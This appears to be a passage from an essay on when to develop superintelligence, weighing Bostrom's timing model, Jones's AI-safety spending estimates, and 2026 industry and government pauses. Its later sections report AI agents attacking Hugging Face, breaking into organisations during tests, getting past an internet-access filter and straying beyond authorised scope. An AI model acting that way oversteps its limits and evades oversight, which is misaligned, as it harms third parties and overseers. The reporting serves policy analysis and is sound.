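In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom's own earlier work did much to establish. He also thinks the model leaves out what living people want, because many care about humanity's future for its own sake, and few would accept even a 1% chance that everyone dies soon in return for a thousand-year life. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence.

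Bostrom's surgery comparison works against him on consent, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient merely because the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. Replying to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that working out the trade-offs does not settle who should decide. He also said he would not defend considering only existing people as the correct view overall, but thought it worth studying as one part of a more complicated view.

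To estimate how much the restriction matters, suppose everyone values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 more years of their own life. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to about 17 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 8%. If they value it ten times as much, the delay is about 39 years and the risk is below 1%. Concern for the future therefore supports a much longer wait, but it doesn't support a permanent halt as long as safety research keeps making progress and other dangers stay small.

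Readers disagreed about how much people care about future generations. One pointed to a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the plainest way. Another replied that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all living people could expect happy lives. The infertility example is good evidence that people care about more than their own generation, but neither example shows how many years of delay they would accept. The same reader objected that Bostrom's reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a remote chance of immortality.

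Another problem is that Bostrom, in a footnote to the paper, allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone then scores the same as one that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would find the second launch monstrous, and the first is worse for anyone who cares about future generations, because it would probably leave none. In reply to a critic, Bostrom said that people may care about unequal outcomes, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress.

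The distinction between doing and allowing harm can also count against an early launch. A developer who launches a system that kills people has caused their deaths, whereas one who waits has allowed others to die of disease. If causing a death counts twice as much as allowing one, a year's delay needs to cut the risk by only about 0.4 percentage points, instead of 0.8, to be worthwhile.

### Spending money instead of time

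People can also reduce the risk by paying for more safety work while development continues. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

Jones starts from the value that American agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per head. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, that could justify paying 5–10% of income each year to remove it completely. His model then allows for spending that only partly works. Its main assumptions are:

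- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance of extinction, which arrives after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and further spending achieves less and less.
- The remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption.

With these assumptions, Jones calculated that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. He then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP was justified in 65.1% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When he gave modest weight to future people, spending at least 1% was justified in 84.2% of the runs.

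The main result is hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life ten years from now at about 120 years' consumption, and consumption equals GDP in his model. The reduction is therefore worth 0.0033 × 120, or about 0.4 years' GDP, roughly a quarter of the cost. The March 2025 version of the equations seems to measure spending against ten years' income but the value of life against one year's.

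If both use the same unit, the best level of spending in the main case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk passes about 2.4%, and at 5% the best level is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His conclusion therefore still holds for people who accept those estimates, but not at the cautious 1% starting risk that made it striking.

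The effectiveness of spending is a guess in either version. Aguirre puts the world's yearly output at $100 trillion, so 1% would be $1 trillion, nearly 3,000 times the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. That much money would end most disputes over whether to fund theory, experiments or lobbying. But enough people able to do the work could not be found or trained quickly, so the early dollars would probably achieve far more than the later ones.

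### What developers did

In 2026 two leading developers stopped some of their work after incidents with their own systems, without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

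These pauses barely changed the baseline. Only two companies stopped work, and only some of it. If every leading developer had stopped completely for two weeks, the Epoch index would have risen about 0.6 points less, compared with a yearly gain of 16. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its score of 167 was on trend.

OpenAI's next pause was broader. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter restricting its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026) instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, and reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters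 (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This changed what happened next at OpenAI but had much less effect on the industry as a whole. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

Bostrom finds a pause by a leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends naturally when a competitor catches up. This also means that it cannot last long when several companies are close together. Anthropic had already taken this into account in February, when it dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. Aguirre was wrong if he meant that no company would ever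 stop alone, but right that competition makes a long pause very difficult.

Some company leaders have asked for a way round this problem. Haggstrom had criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for insisting in an earlier essay that pushing forward was the only option. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to the Indian news agency ANI (September 2026). ETV Bharat reported the same month that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

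Admitting evaluators, as promised, may reveal dangers that would otherwise stay hidden, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Anthropic released its next model ten days after the essay appeared. The proposals that would affect the pace need other companies and governments to take part.

### What governments did, and what slowing costs

The US government declined to slow development. In September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported, and vowed never to "stifle" AI. His administration was now explicitly making the choice that Aguirre had described as implicit. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, NDTV Profit reported that month. It may make companies more careful, but it does not require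 them to slow down.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold further talks by November, according to Axios. Neither promised to limit AI development. The channel could still make a later agreement on limits easier, since each side would need a quick way to find out whether an apparent violation was an accident.

Grace argued in 2022 that people gave up on slowing AI too easily. Bostrom thinks a well-run pause could help, but he lists many ways a bad one could do harm. If governments stop AI too early, people may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where outsiders would see less of it. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban, so that capabilities jump when it ends. A strictly enforced international ban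 would avoid some of these problems, but it could become permanent or require dangerous surveillance powers.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely any of these outcomes is, and reducing one risk can increase another. Stronger enforcement would make it harder for secret projects to continue, but it would also make abuse of power more likely. Aguirre's limits on computing power would reduce the jump from better chips, because they would apply to running AI as well as training it. They would do less to reduce the jump from better algorithms, which let developers achieve more with the same computing power.

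The pauses of 2026 had a more immediate drawback, because they stopped some safety work too. OpenAI's September pause included evaluations of its most capable models, and Anthropic had halted tests by outsiders. Researchers who increasingly depend on AI systems lose time whenever a company switches those systems off. A pause could exempt safety testing, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation, so some of the most informative tests would have to be made much safer first or stay paused.
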